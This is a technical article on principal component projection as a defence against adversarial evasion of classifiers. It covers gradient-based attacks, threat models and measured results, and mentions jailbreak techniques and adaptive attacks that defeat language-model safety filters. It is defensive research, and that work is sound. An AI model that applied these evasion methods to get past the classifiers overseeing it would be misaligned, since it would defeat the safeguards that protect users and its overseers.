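# Principal component projection as a defence against adversarial evasion of safety classifiers

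## Evasion attacks, principal components and what attackers know

Principal component projection is a proposed defence against attempts to fool a classifier. It removes from every input the directions in which ordinary data vary little and passes only the rest to the classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* and tested it on image and human activity recognition. A related proposal measures the removed part and flags the input if that part is too large.

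The defence matters most for safety classifiers, which determine whether a system blocks a harmful input or output. One example is a malware filter. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a research dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers, covering features such as its size, header fields and suspicious strings. A classifier learns from labelled files to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. Spam filters classify messages in a similar way. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer trained a small language model to recognise spam, using most of a public collection of 5,574 text messages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's harmful-request filters for AI chatbots, which screen both users' prompts and the model's replies.

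An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph et al., 2011) separates such attacks from those that tamper with the training data, which most researchers now call poisoning. The evader of a safety classifier wants a false negative, meaning a harmful input that the classifier labels harmless.

Spammers were evading filters long before anyone studied evasion attacks on neural networks. They misspell the words that mark a message as spam, or they pad it with innocent ones. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes the second method, the "good word attack", in which a fairly small number of well-chosen words is enough to get a spam email past simple statistical filters. When filters improved, spammers moved their text into attached images. Defenders responded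 with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to the images. Biggio and Roli use this sequence in *Wild Patterns* to show how attacks lead to new defences and defences to new attacks.

The malware equivalent of the good word is an instruction that never runs but changes how the file looks to a classifier. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes attacks on language models that wrap a request in role-play, search by computer for a string of characters that makes refusal unlikely, or use a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. How often real attackers succeed is harder to establish. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first, though at least five products flagged each one a month or more later. Some of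 those files may have been missed because they were new, not because anyone designed them to evade detection.

### Distortion and the standard attacks

Researchers mostly study evasion on images, because an image is already a list of numbers and a small change to it is easy to define. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10 is harder to classify than MNIST and seems harder to defend. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed defences, found two that helped only on simple data, and warned against judging any defence on MNIST alone.

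Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and δ = x′ − x for the change between them. Distortion is the size of δ, and two ways of measuring it are common:

- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates.
- The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single coordinate.

One attack can be smaller than another under the maximum norm but larger under the Euclidean norm. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 under either norm. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 under the maximum norm but 2.8 under the Euclidean norm.

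Neither norm measures whether an altered program still does its damage, which is what a malware author cares about. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that limits based on such norms match real threats poorly. They defend them as a necessary test, because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers, though passing doesn't guarantee that it will withstand them. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial inputs must be minimal alterations, since an attacker who can make larger changes will do so.

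An untargeted attack succeeds when x′ lands in any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only when x′ lands in a class the attacker chose. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the distinction disappears with two classes, and many safety classifiers have only two, harmful and harmless. Results on ten-class image sets need more careful interpretation, because targeted attacks are harder and generally require more distortion.

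The standard attacks all rely on the gradient, which gives for each coordinate of the input the rate at which some quantity, such as the classifier's loss, changes with that coordinate. (The loss is the penalty for a wrong answer that training tries to make small.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss L for the true class y:

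x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The reason such a crude step works is easiest to see in a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects on the sum cancel on average.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times at a smaller size and, whenever the result exceeds the allowed distortion, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. (This projection is unrelated to principal components.) In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the procedure from many random points and reached similar losses each time, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Taking many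 steps can be much more effective than taking one. Hummel and colleagues trained a small network that classified 98.63% of clean MNIST test images correctly. At a maximum-norm distortion of 0.15, the fast gradient sign method cut its accuracy to 60.20%, and 20 steps of projected gradient descent cut it to 32.47%.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and doing as much damage as possible within it, the attack looks for the cheapest change that produces a chosen error. In the Euclidean version, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out, the attacker minimises

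‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ compares the classifier's raw score for the target class t with its highest score for any other class:

ℓ(x′) = max(highest other score − score of t, −κ)

This loss falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once the target leads by κ, a margin the attacker sets. The constant c balances the two aims. If c is too small, the search changes almost nothing and the attack fails; if it is too large, the search reaches the target class but distorts the input more than necessary. A binary search finds a good value. Carlini and Wagner tested the method on defensive distillation, a training technique that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded every time.

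Finding the nearest point on a linear classifier's decision boundary requires no search. If the classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b, that point lies at Euclidean distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ from x, in a direction parallel to w.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. It starts from n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each a column of d numbers, and subtracts their mean μ from every one of them, which centres the cloud of points on the origin. The covariance matrix of the centred data is

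S = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how each pair of coordinates varies together. Along any direction u of length 1, the data have variance uᵀSu. To find the direction that makes this largest, Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, set the derivative of uᵀSu − λ(uᵀu − 1) to zero, where the second term holds the length of u at 1. The result is

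Su = λu

So the best direction is an eigenvector of S, a vector that S stretches or shrinks without turning it. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ gives uᵀSu = λ, which means that the eigenvalue λ is the variance along that direction. A d-by-d covariance matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and sorting them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest gives the principal components u₁, u₂ and so on. (Statisticians often reserve that name for the data's coordinates along these directions.)

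The first k components retain a share of the total variance equal to the sum of their eigenvalues, λ₁ + … + λₖ, divided by the sum of all d eigenvalues. That share can be high even when k is small. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, where the first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and the second for 16.7%, so two of the nine components hold over 95%. They describe 70% of the total variance as a common but subjective cut-off for choosing k.

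With the first k components as the columns of a matrix Uₖ, the projection onto the principal subspace is

P = Uₖ Uₖᵀ

and any centred input x splits into two perpendicular parts:

x = Px + (I − P)x

The first part lies in the principal subspace, and the second is the residual. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of x. The squared length of the residual is the reconstruction error, which measures what is lost by describing x with k numbers instead of d. Applying P again changes nothing. *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) shows that the k directions of greatest variance also leave the least total reconstruction error on the training data. A new input goes through the same steps, using the mean and components of the training data.

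For example, suppose two measurements each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4. The eigenvalues of S are 9, along the direction (1, 1), and 1, along (1, −1), so the first component alone keeps 90% of the variance. The centred input (3, 1) splits into Px = (2, 2) and the residual (1, −1). Their squared lengths are 8 and 2, which add up to 10, the squared length of the input. The reconstruction error is the residual's squared length, 2.

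This procedure does not use the labels. If the class of an input depended on the difference between the two measurements, projection onto the first component would erase the information that a classifier needs, and the 90% would not reflect this loss. The components also depend on the units of the variables. Jolliffe and Cadima advise dividing each variable by its standard deviation when the variables have different scales. Pixels share a scale, but malware features do not, so without this step a file size in bytes would dominate almost all the other features.

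The components depend on the training data too, so an attacker who can poison that data can change them. Huang and colleagues describe such an attack on a network monitor that used principal components to spot abnormal traffic. The attacker added junk traffic during training, which raised the variance along the route of a planned attack. This tilted the principal subspace towards that route, so the later attack stood out less.

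### What the attacker knows

An attack may fail against a defence only because the attacker did not know the defence was there. Carlini and Wagner (2017) therefore test each defence at three levels of attacker knowledge. An oblivious attacker targets the undefended classifier and is unaware of any defence. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. A full-knowledge, or white-box, attacker also has all the parameters. Attackers at the last two levels are adaptive if they use what they know to design an attack against the classifier and defence together. Carlini and Wagner call the oblivious attacker "zero-knowledge", but Biggio and Roli use that term for an attacker who knows little about the system but can query it and learn from the answers.

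An attacker with limited knowledge of the defended system can still gather similar data, train a substitute, use full knowledge of the substitute to craft inputs that fool it, and submit those inputs to the real system. This often works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task.

Security researchers judge a defence by how well it withstands an attacker who knows everything about it. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle of 1883, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but not necessarily the reverse. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, as cryptography allows secret keys, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. Principal components are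 a poor secret by this standard, because anyone with similar data can compute much the same ones.

Past results support this. In 2013 the designers of a detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on only 0.025% of malicious examples, and they credited the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli recount that this strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so it was a poor test of nonlinear ones, and that an attack following the gradient of such nonlinear classifiers then defeated them. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, a network with an extra class for adversarial inputs detected 98.5% of the oblivious attacker's MNIST images. The attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, and the mean Euclidean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Defences for language models have failed in a similar way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports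 that fixed attacks on two prompt-based defences had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

One objection is that few real attackers have the parameters of a commercial filter. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) offers some support, since the tools it tried could evade an older research classifier but not advanced classifiers within reasonable limits of time and file size. However, those were existing tools, not attacks built for the advanced classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that a threat model should at least assume that attackers know the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. A test with attackers who are unaware of the defence can still rule it out, since a defence that fails this test will also fail the harder ones.

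### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets right. It shows how much accuracy a defence loses when nobody is attacking. Attack success at a fixed distortion is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or assigns to the target class in a targeted attack, when the attacker may change each input by no more than a stated amount. Some papers count only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. For the MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues, projected gradient descent at a distortion of 0.15 succeeds on about two thirds of images by either count. Results at a single distortion can mislead, because a classifier that outperforms another under weak attack may do worse under strong attack. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy over a whole range of distortions.

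The mean distortion needed is the average size of the smallest successful change that an attack finds, and the Carlini-Wagner attack suits this measure. A rise from 2.05 to 2.26 means the attacker has to alter images about 10% more. The figure is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because a better attack might find smaller changes. A higher mean can therefore reflect a stronger defence, or only that the defence has made small changes harder for this attack to find.

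A detector should be judged by both its true positive rate, which is the share of harmful or adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of innocent inputs it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the detectors that Carlini and Wagner trained could catch 70% of adversarial images only by also flagging 40% of ordinary images, even against an oblivious attacker. An accuracy figure can hide both rates. The spam filter of Hummel and colleagues was right on 98.75% of its 558 test messages, but only 71 of those were spam. It caught 66 of the 71, a true positive rate of 93%, and flagged 2 of the 487 legitimate messages, a false positive rate of 0.4%.

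The false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the testers choose. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also reports the share of real user traffic that the filters refused in the first week after deployment.

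## Why dropping low-variance directions should make a classifier harder to fool

In the defence that Bhagoji and colleagues proposed, the defender chooses a matrix B from the training data, trains a classifier f on the transformed data BX, where X holds one training input per column, and classifies every new input x as f(Bx). Here x always stands for a centred input. If the rows of B are the first k principal components, so that B = Uₖᵀ, then Bx lists the k coordinates of x in the principal subspace. The classifier never receives the residual, so an attacker can't change the classification by altering the residual.

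Researchers have used three versions of the idea:

- **Filtering** keeps the existing classifier. The defender replaces x by its projection Px and passes that to a classifier trained on ordinary inputs. Bhagoji and Mittal (2016), in *Dimensionality reduction as a defense against evasion attacks on machine learning classifiers*, a talk that preceded the paper, call this the reconstruction-based defence.
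- **Retraining on coordinates** trains a new classifier on the k numbers Uₖᵀx.
- **Projecting and mapping back** trains a new classifier on Px, which has as many coordinates as the original input.

Px and Uₖᵀx carry the same information, since either determines the other, but they suit different classifiers. If x is an image, Px is also an image, so a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring pixels together, can classify it. The k coordinates of Uₖᵀx have no spatial arrangement, and Carlini and Wagner point out that this rules out convolutional networks.

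The 2016 talk gave separate reasons for filtering and retraining. Filtering should work against existing attacks, which were designed without the defence in mind, because the changes they add have low variance and the projection removes them. Retraining should work because a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, supposedly gets a wider margin in fewer dimensions. But when a linear boundary separates the training data perfectly, this cannot be literally true, because every boundary available in the subspace is also available in the full space, at the same distances from the data. However, the margin depends only on the training points nearest the boundary. The average distance to the boundary can grow even as the smallest distance shrinks, and the average is a better guide to how much an attack must change a typical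 input.

### Large weights and cheap attacks

The argument in the 2017 paper starts from a linear classifier with score w·x + b. Let zᵢ = uᵢ·x be the input's coordinate along the i-th principal component and aᵢ = uᵢ·w the classifier's weight on it. The score is then

Σ aᵢzᵢ + b

The coordinate zᵢ has variance λᵢ, so its typical size is √λᵢ. Component i therefore needs a weight of about 1/√λᵢ to move the score by about 1. If one component has 10,000 times less variance than another, it needs 100 times the weight to move the score as much.

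Those weights also determine how small a change to the input can fool the classifier. The shortest path to the decision boundary runs along w and, for a given score, gets shorter as ‖w‖ grows. If a few low-variance components have very large weights, they make up most of ‖w‖, and the shortest path runs almost entirely along them. Ordinary inputs hardly differ in those directions, so a change that is tiny relative to the whole input can outweigh everything else in the score.

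Dropping these components should therefore weaken the attacker more than the classifier. Suppose they account for 99% of ‖w‖² but only half of the score. Dropping them halves the score but cuts the length of the weight vector to a tenth, so the attacker has to move the input five times as far.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already described the same mechanism in terms of the decision boundary. They showed that tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary brings it much closer to the data but leaves nearly all verdicts unchanged. In one of their calculations, the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the verdict on only 0.2% of inputs, but by their formulas the typical distance to the boundary falls to about a sixth.

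Tanay and Griffin also give a reason to doubt that large weights on low-variance components usually help classification. They trained support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST and varied the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. With weak regularisation, low-variance components dominated the weights, and training error approached zero while test error rose, a sign of overfitting. The machine with the lowest test error had its larger weights on the high-variance components, the opposite of the 1/√λᵢ pattern.

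A classifier can have large weights on low-variance components because it has overfitted or because those components carry real information about the class. Removing them does no harm and may even help if the classifier has overfitted, but it lowers accuracy if they are informative.

### An example with two features

In the second case, two equally common classes have means (2, 0.1) and (−2, −0.1). Each class has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 in the first feature and 0.05 in the second. Each class mean is two noise standard deviations from zero in both features, so the features are equally informative, although the first varies 20 times as much.

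Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, give the best rule for data of this kind. Write μ for the first class's mean and Σ for the covariance matrix within each class. The most accurate classifier is linear, with weights and error

w = Σ⁻¹μ  and  error = Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Here the weights are 2/1² = 2 and 0.1/0.05² = 40. The quantity under the root is 4 + 4 = 8, so the error is Φ(−2.83), or about 0.2%.

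At the class mean (2, 0.1) the score is 2 × 2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8, with half coming from each feature. The weight vector has length √(2² + 40²) ≈ 40.05, so the boundary is only 8/40.05 ≈ 0.20 away. The smallest successful attack moves the input to about (1.99, −0.10), which gives the second feature the value typical of the other class and barely changes the first.

The principal components come from pooling the two classes, which gives variances of 5 and 0.0125 and a covariance of 0.2. The first component lies about 2 degrees from the first axis and holds 99.9% of the variance. The class means are about 2.0 from zero along this component, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0. A classifier that uses only this component has an error of Φ(−2.0), about 2.3%, and an attacker who starts at a class mean needs a change of about 2.0.

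An oblivious attacker still makes the old change of length 0.20. After projection only about 0.02 of it is left, so the input remains 1.98 from the new boundary. (Filtering the original rule gives the same result in this example, because only one direction is left and the classes are symmetric.)

The attack now requires a change ten times as large, but errors on ordinary inputs are also ten times as common. No linear rule could require a much larger change, because the class means are 4.0 apart and the changes needed at the two means therefore cannot average more than about 2.0. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) states more generally that if the class means are close together, any linear classifier with few errors is easy to fool.

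The trade-off can also be much worse. Suppose the class means are (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1) and the noise is as before. The second feature alone still gives an error of 2.3%, and a change of 0.1 is enough to fool the classifier. But the first principal component is now exactly the first axis, which carries no information about the class, so the classifier can only guess after projection.

The argument therefore holds only if the high-variance components carry information about the class, and principal component analysis doesn't test for this. On CIFAR-10, the first few components carry little of this information. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 components hold about 72% of the variance, and that networks trained on them alone can reach at least 99% training accuracy but generalise poorly.

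Comparison with the best possible robust classifier shows the same weakness. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves that for two normal classes like these, the best classifier against an attacker of limited strength is also linear. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues restate its formula for an attacker who may change each feature by up to ε. When the noise in different features is independent, the formula moves each coordinate of μ towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, and then computes the weights as usual. In the first example, ε = 0.05 reduces the weight on the second feature from 40 to 20, and ε = 0.1 reduces it to zero, so the best robust classifier then drops that feature, much as projection does.

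However, the formula drops features according to the gap between the class means, not the features' variance. In the second example, with ε = 0.05, it ignores the first feature and keeps the second, which is the reverse of what projection does. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) likewise proposes trading accuracy for robustness by looking for subspaces where the class means stay apart and the variance is low. Variance does limit the gap, because the variance of the pooled data along any component includes the squared distance of the class means from their midpoint. A low-variance component therefore can't have a large gap, though a high-variance component may have a large gap or none.

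### What projection does to the training objective

The choice of B also changes how a classifier balances its errors against the size of its weights. Bhagoji and colleagues show this for the support vector machine, which minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of input xᵢ. The first term is the regularisation and the second adds up penalties for training inputs on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The constant C sets their relative importance. Training on Bx instead gives a weight vector v in the transformed space and the objective

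½‖v‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(v·Bxᵢ + b))

Since v·Bx = (Bᵀv)·x, the new classifier acts on the original input with weights w = Bᵀv. If B has an inverse, then v = (Bᵀ)⁻¹w and

‖v‖² = wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w

Written in terms of w, the error term is unchanged, and only the regularisation differs. For projection, BᵀB equals P, which has no inverse, so w must lie in the principal subspace, where it carries the usual penalty.

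Anti-whitening, which Bhagoji and colleagues also proposed, is the gradual version. Whitening is a common preprocessing step that rescales every principal component to the same variance. Anti-whitening does the opposite and exaggerates the differences. It uses

B = Λ^(c/2) Uᵀ

where U has all d principal components as its columns, Λ is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues, and c is a positive number that the defender chooses. This multiplies the coordinate along component i by λᵢ^(c/2), and the regularisation term becomes

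‖v‖² = Σ aᵢ² / λᵢᶜ

The penalty on a component's weight increases as the component's variance decreases. In the first example the eigenvalues are about 5.0 and 0.0045, so with c = 1 the penalty on a weight of a given size is about 1,100 times as high for the second component as for the first. Setting c = 0 gives ordinary regularisation, and a larger c brings the method closer to projection. The defender no longer has to choose how many components to keep.

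Unlike projection, anti-whitening keeps all the information in the data, because dividing each coordinate by λᵢ^(c/2) restores the original. A classifier trained with little or no regularisation could therefore undo the transformation and learn the same fragile boundary as it would from the original data. For a support vector machine, the whole benefit comes through the penalty on weights, so it depends on C as well as c.

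Whitening corresponds to c = −1, which means that weights on low-variance components are hardly penalised. Tanay and Griffin tried it on the 3s and 7s. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but the distance between an image and its adversarial version was on the order of 10⁻¹⁸. They attributed this extreme figure to rounding errors, which left a trace of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening then magnified that trace enormously. Even so, the experiment shows that a low test error is weak evidence of robustness.

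In adversarial training, the defender attacks the training inputs and teaches the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) compares spreading these attacks over the principal components of real data in proportion to each component's variance, in inverse proportion to it, and evenly. The inverse and even spreads both worked well. This fits the idea behind anti-whitening that low-variance directions need protection, but it doesn't show that they need more protection than other directions.

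### Why a network does not learn the projection by itself

The first layer of a neural network multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so a network could in principle learn B. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because the loss measures only mistakes on unaltered inputs. In the first example, ignoring the low-variance component would raise the error from 0.2% to 2.3%, and the training data contains no attacked inputs on which ignoring it would reduce the error. Training therefore increases the weight on any component that reduces error on unaltered inputs, even if an attacker would need only a tiny change to exploit it.

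Components that don't help classification can also make a classifier easier to fool. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input coordinate that the weight multiplies. If a coordinate is almost always near zero, training hardly changes its weights, and they stay close to their random starting values. For example, many pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image. The weights on those pixels have little effect on the output for ordinary digits, but they can change it when an attacker alters the pixels. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights like the one in the support vector machine, would shrink these weights, but it applies to all directions, not just low-variance ones.

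*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies Tanay and Griffin's account to neural networks. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, which ordinary training leaves in place. Adversarial training would then affect a network somewhat like the projection does, because relying on those directions increases the loss on attacked inputs.

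*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives direct evidence that ordinary image networks have this weakness. It describes attacks restricted to the low-variance components of two image sets. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could use only the directions that remained after the top components had accounted for 99% of the variance. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the cut-off was 95%. Undefended networks were vulnerable to these attacks on both sets, though less so on SVHN. This confirms that small changes in the part of the input that projection removes can fool a network, but small changes elsewhere may fool it too. The paper suggests that unrestricted attacks had a further advantage because they could also use the high-variance components, which carry most of the information in the images.

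### The attacker inside the principal subspace

Projection does not shrink a change that already lies in the principal subspace. Awasthi and colleagues measure the robustness of a projection by the largest change in its output that an attacker of given strength can cause. Under the Euclidean norm, every projection is equally robust by this measure, whichever components it keeps, because a change of length 0.5 inside the subspace still has length 0.5 afterwards.

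Under the maximum norm, the choice of subspace affects how far an attacker can shift the projected input. If the attacker can change each of n numbers by up to ε, the shift has a Euclidean length of at most ε√n, and some subspaces allow less. Awasthi and colleagues converted the 1,024 values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 to frequency coefficients and found 200-dimensional subspaces that kept over 99% of the signal. Although these subspaces were chosen for robustness, they reduced the largest possible shift by only about a third, from 32ε in the full space to between 19ε and 21ε.

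Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, reduce that reach in another way. They use sparse principal components, each of which involves only a few pixels. For a linear classifier with weights v on the projected input Wx, they prove that no change smaller than

(score in favour of the correct class) / ‖Wᵀv‖

can alter the verdict. The norm in the denominator is the Euclidean length if the attacker's limit is Euclidean, and the sum of absolute values if the limit is on the largest change to any pixel. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an absolute sum of 28, whereas one spread over 49 pixels has an absolute sum of 7. With the same score, the second would require four times as large a change per pixel. Steunou and colleagues expect sparsity to help under the Euclidean norm as well. But by their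 own definition each component has length 1 whether or not it is sparse, so zeros in W don't by themselves reduce the Euclidean norm.

For a linear classifier, ordinary principal components do give some protection inside the subspace. Take two equally common classes with the same normal noise. Along any direction of length 1, the variance of the pooled data is m² + s², where m is the distance of each class mean from their midpoint and s is the standard deviation within a class. In every direction inside the principal subspace this total is at least λₖ, the variance of the last component kept. A classifier with an error of 2.3% or less needs m to be at least 2s, so s² is at most m²/4. It follows that 1.25m² ≥ λₖ, or

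m ≥ 0.89 √λₖ

When the boundary is halfway between the classes, m is also the size of the change an attacker needs to move an input from a class mean to the boundary. In the first example, λ₁ is about 5.0 and the formula gives 2.0, which matches the direct calculation. Keeping more components may recover accuracy, but it lowers λₖ, which weakens the guarantee.

This reasoning fails for a neural network because a curved boundary can separate the classes well and still pass close to most inputs, even in directions of high variance. The CIFAR-10 networks that fitted nearly every training image from 16 components, yet generalised poorly, may well have had such boundaries. The case for projection therefore assumes that an attacker confined to the principal subspace cannot reach the boundary with small changes, which variance alone cannot establish. Bhagoji and Mittal recognised in 2016 that an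 attacker who knew of the defence would add changes along the retained components. They reported that early evaluations favoured the defence even against such an attacker, and listed proofs of its effectiveness as future work.

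## Measured gains in robustness and losses in accuracy

Bhagoji and colleagues published measurements of the defence in 2017, mostly on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1. They projected the training images onto the first k principal components, trained a new classifier on the projected images and attacked it with altered versions of the 10,000 test images. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier had labelled the original image correctly. They tested the defence against oblivious and white-box attackers.

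### A linear classifier

The first target was a linear support vector machine that computes a score for each digit and chooses the digit with the highest score. The best attack on it moves the image straight to the nearest of the nine boundaries between the correct digit and the others. The white-box attacker does the same to the defended machine, using the weights Bᵀv. The distances to these boundaries are exact, whereas a neural network may be less robust than the attacks tried on it suggest.

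Without a defence, a change of length 0.16 was enough to make the classifier misclassify half of the test images. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, that is less than two steps per pixel on a 256-step grey scale. When the images were projected onto 80 principal components, the white-box attacker needed a change of length 0.95, almost six times as large, to get half of them misclassified.

How well the defence worked depended heavily on what the attacker knew. At distortion 0.5, attacks on the undefended machine succeeded 99% of the time. With the defence set to k = 80, the oblivious attacker succeeded on 2% of images and the white-box attacker on 19.75%. Doubling the distortion to 1.0 raised the oblivious attacker's success rate only to 3.4%, because the projection removed most of the added distortion. The white-box attacker's success rate rose to about half.

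Dropping components with almost no variance already helped against the oblivious attacker. The first 331 components hold 99% of the variance in MNIST, and keeping only those cut the attack's success rate at distortion 1.0 from 100% to 56.7%. Keeping 100 components cut it to 5.9%. The rate was 3.4% with 80 components, rose to 4.4% with 30 and fell to 1.42% with 10.

The machine's weights fit the theory. Before projection, many low-variance components had large weights. The main exception was the first component, which had the largest weight because it lies close to the direction that separates the class means. After projection, the link between low variance and large weight mostly disappeared. For comparison, Bhagoji and colleagues tried adversarial training on the same kind of machine, and it hardly improved robustness.

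### A small neural network

The second target was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The white-box attacks included the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a variant of the fast gradient sign method that takes one step of fixed Euclidean length along the gradient. With 40 components, the attacks had the following success rates.

| White-box attack | Distortion | Success without defence | Success with k = 40 |
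|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (Euclidean) | 1.0 | 41.42% | 16.7% |
| One gradient step (Euclidean) | 1.5 | 72.42% | 39.19% |
| Fast gradient sign (maximum norm) | 0.05 | 41.64% | 10.14% |
| Fast gradient sign (maximum norm) | 0.11 | 91.59% | 48.92% |
| Carlini-Wagner (Euclidean) | 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner (Euclidean) | 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% |

The defence helped in every case, but less against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. At distortion 1.5, it prevented 46% of the one-step attack's successes but only 29% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's. With the defence in place, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a distortion of 2.16 instead of 1.5 to succeed on 90% of images, an increase of 44%.

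That gain is small compared with the linear machine's, where projection onto 40 components (k = 40) raised the distortion needed for 98% attack success from 0.5 to 2.5. But the linear machine was much less robust to begin with. Even with k = 40, a distortion of 1.75 fooled it on 86.6% of images, close to the small network's result with no defence. The projected linear machine was also much less accurate than that network.

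In another test, the attacker used the small network to design one-step changes, then submitted the altered inputs to a larger network with three hidden layers of 200 units. Projection onto 40 components cut the attack's success rate at distortion 1.5 from 51.2% to 13.2%. This attacker did not know about the projection, so the result again overstates the defence's strength.

Bhagoji and colleagues found that projection only marginally improved the robustness of a convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 98.91%. They suspected that it removes local detail on which such networks rely. The small gain matters because convolutional networks classify images better than fully connected ones, and Carlini and Wagner later found that almost any undefended convolutional network was harder to fool than the best fully connected network defended by projection.

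### Clean accuracy and the choice of k

Clean accuracy on MNIST changed as follows as Bhagoji and colleagues removed components.

| Components kept | Small network | Linear machine |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 97.47% | 91.52% |
| 784 | 97.32% | 91.54% |
| 331 | 97.35% | 91.37% |
| 100 | 97.36% | 90.89% |
| 80 | 97.25% | 90.64% |
| 60 | 97.38% | 90.47% |
| 40 | 96.71% | 89.03% |

Keeping all 784 components loses no information, since it only rotates the data. The network's accuracy still moved by 0.15 percentage points, so a difference of that size is no evidence of a cost. By this standard the network lost little or nothing down to k = 60, and then 0.76 points at k = 40. The linear machine lost accuracy more steadily: 0.88 points at k = 80 and 2.49 at k = 40. (A summary table in the same paper puts the linear machine's loss at k = 80 at only 0.22%. That is the network's loss at k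 = 80, so it is probably a slip.)

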